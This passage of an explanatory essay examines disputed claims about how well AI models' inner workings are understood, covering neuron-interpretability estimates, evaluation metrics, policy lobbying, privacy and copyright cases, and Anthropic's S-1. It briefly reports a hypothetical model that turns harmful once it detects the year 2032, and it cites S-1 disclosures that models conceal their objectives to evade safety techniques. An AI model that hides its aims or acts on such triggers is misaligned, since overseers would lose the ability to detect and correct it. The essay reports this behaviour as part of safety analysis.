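Anthropic's change of priorities doesn't mean it has abandoned the 2027 goal in Amodei's essay, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems". A tool could detect most problems without explaining most of the network, and building practical monitors is a more direct way to meet the goal than fully explaining the network's mechanisms. But in December 2026, Anthropic's own interpretability team still did not trust its monitors to be the main defence.

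## The dispute over what share of a model is understood

On 15 October 2026, seven weeks before Anthropic's team announced its change of priorities, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published a much more hopeful view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that researchers had misread the evidence that networks are tangled, and that they can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Headlines the next day put the understood share of neurons at 90% or 99%. Within days a critic answered that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Most of the gap between these figures comes from counting different things.

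### A neuron for cats and cars

*Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a 19 October *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that Cammarata helped develop ways of studying single neurons when he worked at OpenAI, and had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. His essay returns to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

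Researchers usually explained such polysemantic neurons by superposition. On this theory, a network that runs out of neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones because those concepts don't interfere with each other. Many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so the one the network uses reveals almost nothing. Anyone who wants to study the network must first separate the concepts, and sparse autoencoders are designed to do this.

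Cammarata now thinks the famous examples were mistakes, including one of his own. In his view, the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now writes that no later neuron uses that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit like it.

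Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements meant to help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training images the same. He found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the modified network's last layer easy to interpret, whereas researchers had found almost none interpretable in the original's.

Cammarata's best evidence against superposition comes from changing the network's size. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they have too few neurons, small networks should do it most. He trained versions of the modified network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had broader neurons instead, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. This is a fair test of the theory for this network, but a language model handles far more concepts than an image classifier, so it could still have too few neurons even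 if InceptionV1 did not.

For language models, Cammarata relies on a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new uses the way a tree branch grows side branches. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the first and last of these uses would call the neuron polysemantic. But an investigator who is free to look for a link can find one between almost any two things. Watching a neuron during training is a good safeguard, because the link should appear before the use that depends on it. Cammarata has done this and writes that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

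### Poles, jobs and thresholds

The 90% figure comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In GPT-2 a neuron is either active or close to zero. A neuron in Qwen calculates two weighted sums, *g* and *u*, and multiplies them after passing *g* through a curve:

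activation = *g* / (1 + *e*⁻ᵍ) × *u*

If *g* is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when *u* is 2 and about −5.7 when *u* is −2. A neuron can therefore activate strongly in either direction, and it may serve a different function in each. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examine the positive and negative extremes, or poles, separately in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire that Cammarata co-wrote. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. Even on Cammarata's estimate, some 65,000 to 130,000 poles remain unexplained.

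The figures from 2023 were very different. Anthropic had a person rate neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater had no idea what it did. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

In that project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in a version of GPT-2, then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. A neuron passed if the predicted and real activations had a correlation above 0.7, meaning the predictions accounted for about half the variation. When the researchers tested only on random text, leaving out the passages that activated a neuron most, the share that passed fell to about 0.2%. Cammarata's 90% is an estimate of the share of poles with one recognisable job, and a neuron can have one job and still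 be hard to predict. The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects a different definition of success as well as better tools and newer models.

Cammarata acknowledges in a long footnote that his number depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If the auditor counts the weak responses, each neuron detects more things, though those things are related.

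His tools could also make a neuron look more mixed than it was. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions until he realised that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool didn't show this because it analysed only earlier words. In smaller samples that he examined closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

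### How 90% became 99%

On 16 October the Chinese portal Sina carried DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), whose title means "Is AI about to crack AI's black box?" In the rest of the headline, DeepTech said that the functions of 90% of neurons could be explained. It left out that this was a preliminary estimate for one model, but it didn't exaggerate the number. Cammarata's own count would put the explained share at about 97%, because he thinks he also understands the poles with two functions.

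That evening a second technology site published 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, which Sina also carried. The headline translates as "Everything overturned! In a 10,000-character essay, Nick Cammarata declares that AI is not a black box and 99% of neurons are clearly visible." The 99% matches Cammarata's result for the last layer of the modified InceptionV1, but he estimated 90% for a language model.

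Nine percentage points understates the difference. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into about 1,000 labelled categories, such as breeds of dog, and its last layer comes directly before that choice, so the roles of that layer's neurons are unusually easy to name. Cammarata had also changed the network's design to make it learn better. Readers of the headline would naturally think of ChatGPT or Claude, but the number provides no information about either.

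The phrase "not a black box" also changes the claim. In his subtitle, Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and he told *MIT Technology Review* that some people had taken it too far. He said the good news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. *Media Monitor* mentions two less restrained researchers, one who called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another who thought it the most important AI paper of the year. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman took a particular interest in it during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire.

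### What a neuron's description can predict

The companion paper, which Goodfire published on 10 November, gives better evidence than the essay because it tests descriptions against new data. It concerns another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. Tigges and colleagues report that most of the model's neurons have either one kind of function or one that matters far more than the rest. They accept that some are truly polysemantic, such as one that is mainly about Colorado but has a rare "Tornado" mode.

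AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. A second model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time when distinguishing activating passages from random text. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because a description that only summarised known examples would be unlikely to lead to stronger ones.

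A neuron description that is 95% accurate is still less useful for monitoring than it sounds. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to one passage in 1,000, and predictions based on the description are wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the passage activates the neuron. Among 1,000 passages, there would be a 95% chance of flagging the one that activates the neuron, but about 50 others would be flagged by mistake. Only about 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

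Another objection concerns text on which nobody has tested a description of a model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) praised both Goodfire texts and expected at least some of the work to transfer to other models, but regretted that outsiders can't check it on models whose designs are secret. The writer also recalled that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability largely to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations, where people most want it.

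### Less than 0.01%

The replies that *MIT Technology Review* collected were less enthusiastic than the headlines. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Better-behaved neurons would remove only some of the obstacles that his team at Google DeepMind had listed in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

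Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center made the strongest objection. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

*Media Monitor* gives no unit or method for Hilton's percentage. It could be the share of the weights, the computation or the behaviour that researchers can explain. Such a round figure is more likely to be a rough judgement than a measurement. His research suggests what he would accept as understanding. *Returning to ARC*, a post by the centre's executive director, describes the centre's aim as finding mechanistic explanations of networks' behaviour and using them to detect and correct misalignment. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) considered how to estimate the chance of a catastrophic action so rare that no practical number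 of random tests would reveal it. His example was a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

A list of neurons' jobs would help with this problem but not solve it. Even if the list included a neuron for dates and another for deception, Hilton would still need to know whether the model ever combines them, under what conditions, and what it does next. His team's experiments used transformers with one to four layers, which indicates how far this kind of explanation is from covering the largest models.

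### Labelled neurons and explained connections

The figures of 90% and 0.01% can both be true of one model, just as a staff directory can correctly list nearly everyone's job without explaining why the company closed a factory.

In Qwen3-32B, every neuron can directly influence every neuron in every later layer, which gives roughly 1.3 trillion connections. If researchers had correctly labelled 90% of the neurons and knew the purpose of 100 million connections, far more than anyone has traced, they would still understand less than 0.01% of the connections.

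This isn't necessarily the calculation Hilton had in mind. It understates the share of the model that is understood because it gives too much weight to the connections, most of which probably matter very little. But counting neurons overstates the share, because it leaves out attention. About a quarter of Qwen3-32B's weights lie outside its neurons, mostly in the attention operations.

Cammarata concedes that combinations of neurons are a further problem. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq describes an imaginary model that has learned facts about 1,000 animals. It represents each animal as a combination of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some circuits recall facts about elephants by detecting the combination that represents "elephant". Others use a single attribute, for example to infer that a furry animal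 might trouble someone with an allergy.

If researchers describe this model by its attributes, the circuit for allergies looks simple, but the one for elephants has 50 connections. Describing it by its animals makes the elephant circuit look simple, but then anything that depends on size has 1,000 small connections. Both lists are correct, but neither makes the whole model easy to follow. One reader objected that the attributes must be the real units, because this model can't represent an elephant apart from an elephant's attributes. Bushnaq replied that the model still has circuits that respond to elephants in particular, and that researchers would struggle to notice them in a diagram made only of attributes. He suggests finding the circuits first and working out the features from what the circuits use. If real models resemble his example, a complete and accurate list of neurons could leave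 much of the computation obscure.

### A score of 98.75%

Researchers can measure how much of a model's performance an explanation accounts for. They replace some of the model's activations with the values that the explanation predicts, let the model carry on from there, and see how much worse it becomes at predicting text. A common way of reporting the result is "loss recovered", which compares the damage with what a useless explanation would do:

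loss recovered = (useless loss − new loss) / (useless loss − original loss)

Suppose a hypothetical model has a loss of 2.0. Replacing its activations with the explanation's values raises the loss to 2.1, while replacing them with a useless explanation, such as all zeros, raises it to 10. The loss recovered is (10 − 2.1) / (10 − 2.0), or 98.75%, which sounds as if the explanation is almost complete.

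That score is high mostly because the useless explanation is so bad. It is easy to damage a model severely, and any explanation that leaves it able to produce ordinary English will look excellent by comparison. If the useless explanation had given a loss of 4 instead of 10, the same result would have scored 95%.

In 2024, when sparse autoencoders were at their most popular, Bushnaq recommended asking instead how much computing power developers would need to train a model that performed only as well as the altered one. Answering this for the invented model requires separating the loss that training can reduce from the loss that it can't. No model can predict every next word, because people could reasonably have written something else. Suppose this irreducible part is 1.0. The original model then has a reducible loss of 1.0, and the altered model has 1.1.

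Suppose also that reducible loss falls in proportion to computing power, *C*, raised to the power −0.05. This is a slow decline, so even a small difference in loss corresponds to a great deal of computing:

1.1 = (*C*(altered) / *C*(original))⁻⁰·⁰⁵

Raising both sides to the power −20 gives a ratio of 1.1⁻²⁰, or about 0.15. The altered model performs like one trained with 15% of the original's computing power. The two measures move apart quickly as the explanation gets worse:

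| Loss with the explanation's values | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.01 | 99.9% | 82% |
| 2.10 | 98.75% | 15% |
| 2.50 | 93.75% | 0.03% |
| 3.00 | 87.5% | 0.0001% |

Real sparse autoencoders did badly on Bushnaq's measure. He estimated that inserting one of the best into a single layer usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. The best published result he knew of was about a tenth, from an autoencoder with 16 million features that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. Tracing circuits would mean inserting autoencoders at several layers at once, which could lower performance further. Bushnaq thought that many people outside the field didn't realise how badly autoencoders did, because papers reported raw losses or loss recovered.

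A raw loss can mislead because the same increase means more in a better model. Bushnaq pointed out that an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. If the irreducible loss is 1.0, the first increase doubles the reducible part, while the second raises it by only 14%.

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 autoencoder, largely agreed with him. Nanda did too, but replied that researchers often can't find the right curve for converting loss into computing power. In the invented example, if the curve's exponent were −0.1 instead of −0.05, the altered model would match one trained with 39% of the computing power, not 15%. Nanda also guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite the damage, and wanted researchers to judge them by practical tasks. His team later did so and published the disappointing results in March 2025.

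The 15% figure also doesn't measure how much of the model the explanation covers. As Bushnaq noted, a researcher can reproduce a network's performance perfectly by describing it in terms of its own neurons, without explaining anything. This matters for Goodfire's approach, which avoids the damage that autoencoders do by keeping the original neurons. The proper test is to replace the neurons' activations with what their written descriptions predict.

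Tigges and colleagues did a version of this. They switched a neuron off, then supplied activations that a model had predicted from the neuron's description, concentrating on the neuron's strongest responses. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. That is a good result for plain-language descriptions, but the measure is also a kind of "loss recovered", with the switched-off neuron as the useless explanation. The test does not show what would happen if descriptions replaced all of a model's neurons at once, when errors in one layer would feed into the next.

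Goodfire's other headline result, a 2.9% increase in loss after removing the weakest 92.2% of activations, looks larger on Bushnaq's scale. In the invented model, that increase would raise the loss from 2.0 to 2.058, matching a model trained with about a third of the computing power. The fraction for Qwen could be higher or lower, depending on its actual loss and scaling curve. But a small percentage increase in loss may come from removing many weak activations that each contribute a little.

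Both scores can also be high when an explanation misses rare behaviour, such as that of Hilton's model that waits for 2032. Suppose a harmful behaviour affects one token in a million, and an explanation that misses it raises the loss on that token by 8. The average loss rises by only 0.000008. In the invented example, that explanation would recover 99.9999% of the loss, and the equivalent share of computing power would be over 99.9%, even though the explanation omits the behaviour a safety researcher was looking for.

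### From 1% mapped to 99% unknowable

People can make the opposite mistake with a low percentage. Features and decisions are different things, and a model uses some features far more often than others, so if researchers had mapped only 1% of a model's features, it wouldn't follow that 99% of its decisions were unknowable.

A hypothetical model might have a million features and use 20 of them for each answer. If researchers have mapped the 10,000 most common features, and these account for 90% of all uses, the chance that they have mapped all 20 behind a given answer is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, assuming each use is independent of the others. They would have mapped at least some of the features behind nearly every answer. If they had instead mapped 10,000 features at random, they would have at least one of the 20 for about 18% of answers and practically never all 20. Researchers who have mapped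 1% of a model's features may therefore be able to explain much more than 1% of its answers, or almost none, depending on which features they mapped.

Calling the rest "unknowable" is a separate error, because an unmapped feature may be one that nobody has paid to look for, as with most of Claude's in 2024. Researchers can also investigate a particular answer without a full catalogue, as they did with the Dallas question. To say they had mapped 1% of the features, they would need to know how many the model has in total. Nobody has counted them, and if Cammarata is right that one neuron for cars can divide into many as a network grows, the total depends partly on how finely the person counting divides them.

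## What lawmakers and courts are told

None of the researchers who disagree about percentages thinks anyone has explained a whole language model. Yet in November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told President Biden that the black-box problem had been solved, and it later told the British Parliament the same.

### “Resolved”

Biden had just signed an executive order that called for government guidelines on testing AI models and required some developers to report to the government. Andreessen Horowitz objected in a letter that it made public on 3 November. The firm wrote that AI safety advocates often bring up the "black box" nature of models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website by the writers of a book against building superhuman AI, quotes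 the disputed sentence. The firm said the advancements ensured "the integrity of open-source code models", but didn't name them.

The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed the letter. So did the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. The Press Herald also names the chief executives of Replit, Shopify and Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models.

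Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, repeated the claim at a Senate forum on 6 December, telling senators that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). The firm seems to have adapted one text for several audiences. Casado told the Senate that "America's AI leadership is crucial", and the same words appear in the evidence Andreessen Horowitz sent to a House of Lords committee, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*. Other sentences in the British version have "U.K." where Casado's statement has "America".

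In all three texts the firm was arguing against new restrictions on open-source AI. Casado argued partly that thousands of people read open-source code line by line and find its flaws, which makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary". This is a good argument about code, but outsiders can't find flaws in a model's weights by reading them, though they can download them, test the model and run experiments on it. Unless the black-box problem had been solved, the argument applied to the short program that runs a model and hardly at all to the model itself. At least this part of Casado's case therefore depended on the claim that the problem had been solved.

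The claim was false when the firm made it. Anthropic had found features only in a very small experimental model, and its work on Claude 3 Sonnet was more than six months away. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that almost any machine-learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false", and that it was not a reasonable misinterpretation. Almost two years later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gave a long review of what remained unsolved. Nanda and researchers from Anthropic were among its many authors.

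By June 2024, two of the people involved had conceded that the sentence was untrue. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and said he "hadn't proofread" the letter, but added that the issue didn't matter much to him. Casado made his concession when pressed. He later told Fortune (2024), speaking about AI regulation in general, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias". According to *If Anyone Builds It*, neither the firm nor any signatory is known to have corrected the record with either government.

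The Lords committee did not adopt the firm's false claim. It wrote that people typically describe a model's process as a "black box" because they can't always trace how it gets from an input to an output (House of Lords, 2024). The firm's argument about competition had some success. The committee quoted its warning against letting large AI companies form a "government-protected cartel" and recommended that new rules should not stifle low-risk providers of open models.

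Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of Biden's order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, which ended the forum Casado had addressed, Schumer (2023) said that competition from open-source developers could help with safety, but only if the leading developers took a more modular approach. In July 2024, O'Brien (2024) reported in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* that the Biden administration saw no need for restrictions yet. Horowitz's firm has kept the same aim, and in July 2026 it signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that supports open-weight models on grounds of competition and national strength.

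### Asking for money

Researchers who want public money for interpretability have a reason to describe models as poorly understood now but possible to understand. Bau, McGrath and colleagues described them this way in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* in March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting proposals for its AI Action Plan. They called current AI systems "black boxes" and wrote that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach".

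The submission asked the government to fund interpretability research, set aside computing power for it and create a working group on standards. It recommended funding one project by name, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which co-author David Bau directs. Co-author Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, and another co-author co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that companies and governments hire to audit models. The submission lists all these affiliations, so officials could take them into account.

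The fabric is meant to let outside researchers study models whose weights are secret. A company keeps its weights on a secure system, and researchers send in code that runs there beside the model. They can study and alter the activations, which would give them many of the benefits of an open-weight model, but they can't copy the weights. The fabric wouldn't explain the activations, which is why Bau and colleagues also wanted money for research.

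"Black boxes" was a fair description in March 2025. It fit the closed American models that the submission criticises both because outsiders couldn't inspect the activations and because nobody could explain most of them. The promise that no mystery is out of reach had much less support. Bau and colleagues cited the grandmasters who learned concepts from AlphaZero, and mentioned that one of them later became world champion. But the researchers in that study had discarded nearly all the candidate concepts before they taught any to the players, and a later world title doesn't show that a few dozen puzzles contributed to it.

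The submission also appealed to rivalry with China. Bau and colleagues wrote that only Chinese reasoning models gave researchers the access they needed, because OpenAI kept its own closed. That was roughly right in March, but OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models in August 2025. Andreessen Horowitz had used the same rivalry to argue against regulation, so a lawmaker could hear that China might win because American models were too restricted or because research into understanding them was underfunded.

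The Trump administration's Action Plan, published in July 2025, described the inner workings of the most advanced systems as "poorly understood". It said that technologists know how language models work at a high level but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". This is one of the most accurate short statements any government has made on the subject, because it distinguishes knowing a model's general design from knowing why it gave a particular answer, although "often" is, if anything, too mild.

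The administration cared about this for military reasons as much as scientific ones. It argued that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake, and it proposed a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The same plan accepted that models were poorly understood but still encouraged open-source and open-weight AI. Andreessen Horowitz had made the opposite claim, that models were well understood, when it argued for this policy to Biden.

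*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo with a similar purpose, recommends that the government fund research, sign agreements with companies and interpretability groups, and prefer interpretable systems when it buys AI. It suggests that agencies count a lack of understanding of a system as part of that system's cost.

That would give companies a commercial reason to explain their models, since an appeal to public spirit may not be enough. But an agency would first need to know which of two systems is more interpretable, and the memo's author concedes that nobody has a good way to rank them. A company with impressive diagrams could score well even if they explained little of its model's behaviour. The author thanks several interpretability researchers for their comments, including Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq,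 whose measure of sparse autoencoders shows how easily a score can make an explanation look better than it is.

### Asking for rules, or for a halt

Others cite the same ignorance to lawmakers because they want limits on AI. At their most modest, they argue that if nobody can inspect a model's reasoning, somebody independent should at least test its behaviour. OpenAI (2024) made a similar case in evidence it wrote for the Lords inquiry in December 2023. It called the measurement of risks from the most advanced systems "still nascent" and didn't claim to see inside its models. It supported more research on tests, examination by independent experts and extra obligations for some systems.

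The statement was accurate, and it suited OpenAI. A company that already spends heavily on testing its models can comply with a testing requirement more easily than a start-up can. Andreessen Horowitz made this point in its complaint about cartels, although a rule that benefits a large company can still be a good one. Amodei wanted companies to disclose their safety practices and opposed compulsory scans.

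Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book behind If Anyone Builds It, want much more than testing. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have studied the technical tools that governments would need to slow or stop AI (Clark, *Import AI 421*). On their web page, they answer "No" to the question of whether experts understand what goes on inside AIs. They compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, whose engineers could have explained every number in it. They write that interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding.

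They admit they didn't calculate the thousandth. Their estimate of how far the field has come towards solving the big problems in AI is also a guess, ranging from one fiftieth to one five-thousandth. A hundredfold range is an honest way to show uncertainty, but it gives lawmakers little to act on. The one-word answer is close to right about learned mechanisms, but not about design and training.

Their best example is from late 2024, when a small version of Meta's Llama answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce looked at which activations were strong when it answered, and found several that they associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When they suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but thought that anyone could easily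 have fixed the same mistake in a five-line program.

Ignorance of how an AI system works isn't enough to support the argument for a halt. It means that nobody can rule out dangerous aims by looking inside the system, but it doesn't by itself make such aims likely. Yudkowsky and Soares have other arguments that they are likely, and most of the disagreement is about those. They also hold that reading a model's thoughts wouldn't let anyone change them at will. This claim is easier to test, because people have been asking developers since 2023 to change what their models have learned.

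### A wrong date of birth

European data-protection law gives people the right to have a company correct false information about them. In April 2023 Italy's data-protection authority reported that OpenAI had agreed to let people have inaccurate information erased, but had said that correcting it was technically impossible for the time being. OpenAI was seeking permission to operate ChatGPT in Italy again, which the authority granted.

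A year later Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner, found that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for him. His organisation, noyb, complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure, and Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and OpenAI had told him this was impossible. According to CPO Magazine, it offered to filter or block queries about him instead.

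According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI also couldn't say where the date came from or what ChatGPT stored about individuals. OpenAI argued that "factual accuracy in large language models remains an area of active research". Datenschutz notizen reports that when Schrems asked for the personal data OpenAI held, the company sent only account information.

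Whether correction was impossible depends on what counts as a correction. A developer has several ways to stop a false statement:

| Method | What the developer does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | Adds a filter that stops replies about the person | The filter also stops true statements |
| Supply the fact | Adds a search result or a note to the prompt | The false answer may return when the note is missing |
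| Edit the weights | Changes the few weights that seem to matter most | Other answers may get worse |
| Retrain | Removes the false text and trains a new model | The cost is enormous, and the new model may guess wrongly |

Researchers had been editing single facts in small models since 2022. The Federation of American Scientists memo calls editing a "surgical tool" with side effects, and reports that unlearning has side effects too. "Impossible" was a fair summary for a product with millions of users, but too strong as a statement about the science. OpenAI could accurately have said that it knew no reliable way to correct one fact without damaging others.

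OpenAI's answer about the source is less convincing, because a company can search for a person's name in the training text it still holds, which requires no interpretability. OpenAI may well have been unable to tell why the model produced that date. The model could have learned it from a false web page, mixed up two people or produced a plausible guess, in which case there was no record to correct. Finding a page with the wrong date wouldn't prove that the page caused the answer, but Schrems would still learn something about the data OpenAI had used, so this part of the complaint was about disclosure.

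Schrems wanted the data protection authority to investigate OpenAI and make it comply, so noyb had a reason to present the admission as starkly as possible. The group wrote that OpenAI "doesn't seem to care", but a failure to correct a birthday is weak evidence of that.

The group's next, much more serious case concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. ChatGPT had invented the murders, but the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* notes that the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town were correct. OpenAI later updated ChatGPT and the story stopped appearing, but noyb maintained its complaint.

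ChatGPT can search the web before it answers, and adding a page about the real Holmen to the prompt would be enough to change the reply. The update therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had learned to correct a model's weights, and nobody outside the company could tell whether the false story could still be recovered from them. Holmen would care most about what other people read about him in ChatGPT's answers, and the new answer was a real remedy for that, if it lasted.

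### Nine songs and two billion pictures

In copyright cases, developers have been more confident about what their models contain. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in answer to simple prompts. OpenAI told the Munich Regional Court that its models don't store or copy particular training texts, and that their weights reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It had similarly described training to the House of Lords as learning "patterns and concepts" from trillions of words. On 11 November 2025 the court rejected OpenAI's arguments that the model contained no copies and that users were responsible for what their prompts produced.

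OpenAI's description is accurate about how a model stores information, since the weights contain no file of lyrics. It was wrong about what can be recovered from the weights for these songs. If a lyric is 200 tokens long and a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, the chance of producing the whole lyric is 0.5²⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁶⁰. To succeed half the time, the model needs an average probability of about 0.997 per token. If the words aren't in the prompt or in a search result, nearly all the information must come from the weights. The court likewise ruled out coincidence, because the lyrics were too long and complex.

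A week earlier the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about another kind of model, the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty Images had sued its maker, Stability AI, but dropped its main claim, which was about training, during the trial. One remaining question was whether the model itself was an illegal copy of Getty's photographs. The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Stability AI that it was not, because the finished weights did not store the photographs.

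Stable Diffusion cannot have stored almost any of the pictures it was trained on. An early version had about a billion weights, which take up some four gigabytes, and its developers trained it on roughly two billion pictures. That leaves about two bytes per picture, far too little to store one. But some pictures can be recovered. In 2023, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini generated images from the captions of 350,000 pictures that appeared repeatedly in the training data, and obtained near-copies of about a hundred. It would therefore be false to claim that such models store no pictures, though the judge's finding about Getty's photographs may be correct.

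The two rulings are compatible on the facts, because German songs that appear on thousands of websites are much easier to memorise than a typical stock photograph. But they differ on the law. The Munich court held that information spread across weights can be a copy if somebody can recover the work from it.

OpenAI's position in Munich is harder to reconcile with its answer to Schrems. A company that can't say what its model stores about a person can't easily assure a court that the model stores no particular song. The statements could both be true if OpenAI meant, in its answer to Schrems, that it has no index of what the model has learned, and in Munich only that the model contains no ordinary database. But the judges needed to know whether the lyrics could be recovered from the model, and GEMA used prompts to show that they could.

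European data-protection authorities have moved towards the same kind of test. Hamburg's commissioner argued in July 2024 that language models don't store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the authorities, was more cautious in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that authorities should consider in each case how likely it is that somebody could extract the data. Such a test can prove that a model has memorised something, but it is much weaker proof that a model hasn't, because an untried prompt might still bring the text out.

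## What investors, customers and the public are told

Andreessen Horowitz ran little legal risk when it told two governments that the black-box problem was solved, but a company that sells shares to the American public faces much more. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the company's registration document contains an important falsehood or omits an important fact that it should have included.

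### Ninety-four pages of risks

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* on 26 October 2026. The cover has the standard notice that no regulator has vouched for the document's accuracy. It also states that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must weigh shareholders' financial interests against other aims, including the responsible development of AI.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the S-1's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Its models also write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it.

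These warnings are about measuring behaviour, and accepting them requires no view on whether people understand Claude's mechanisms. They are still less optimistic than Amodei's 2025 essay, which said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Both could prove right if ordinary tests get worse while tools for reading activations get better. Lindsey gave researchers much the same warning five weeks after the filing and presented white-box monitoring as part of the answer.

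Nolan thought the filing contained perhaps the wildest risk disclosures any company going public had made. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing the danger down "quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. Nolan compared the filing with those of other companies selling shares, most of which have no reason to mention human extinction, while Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Mowshowitz's comparison is the useful one for finding out whether a company changes its story to suit its audience.

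A frank risk factor can also protect the company that discloses it. American courts have let shareholders sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened, so lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. The warning about measuring alignment might put off a few buyers, but it could save Anthropic a lot of money in court if a model later did something terrible.

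Companies can describe themselves more freely elsewhere. In the description supplied to search engines for the web page announcing the filing, Anthropic (2026) says it is "working to build reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems". This is accurate as a statement of aims, but a hurried investor could easily take it as a description of the product.

### Selling the opening of the box

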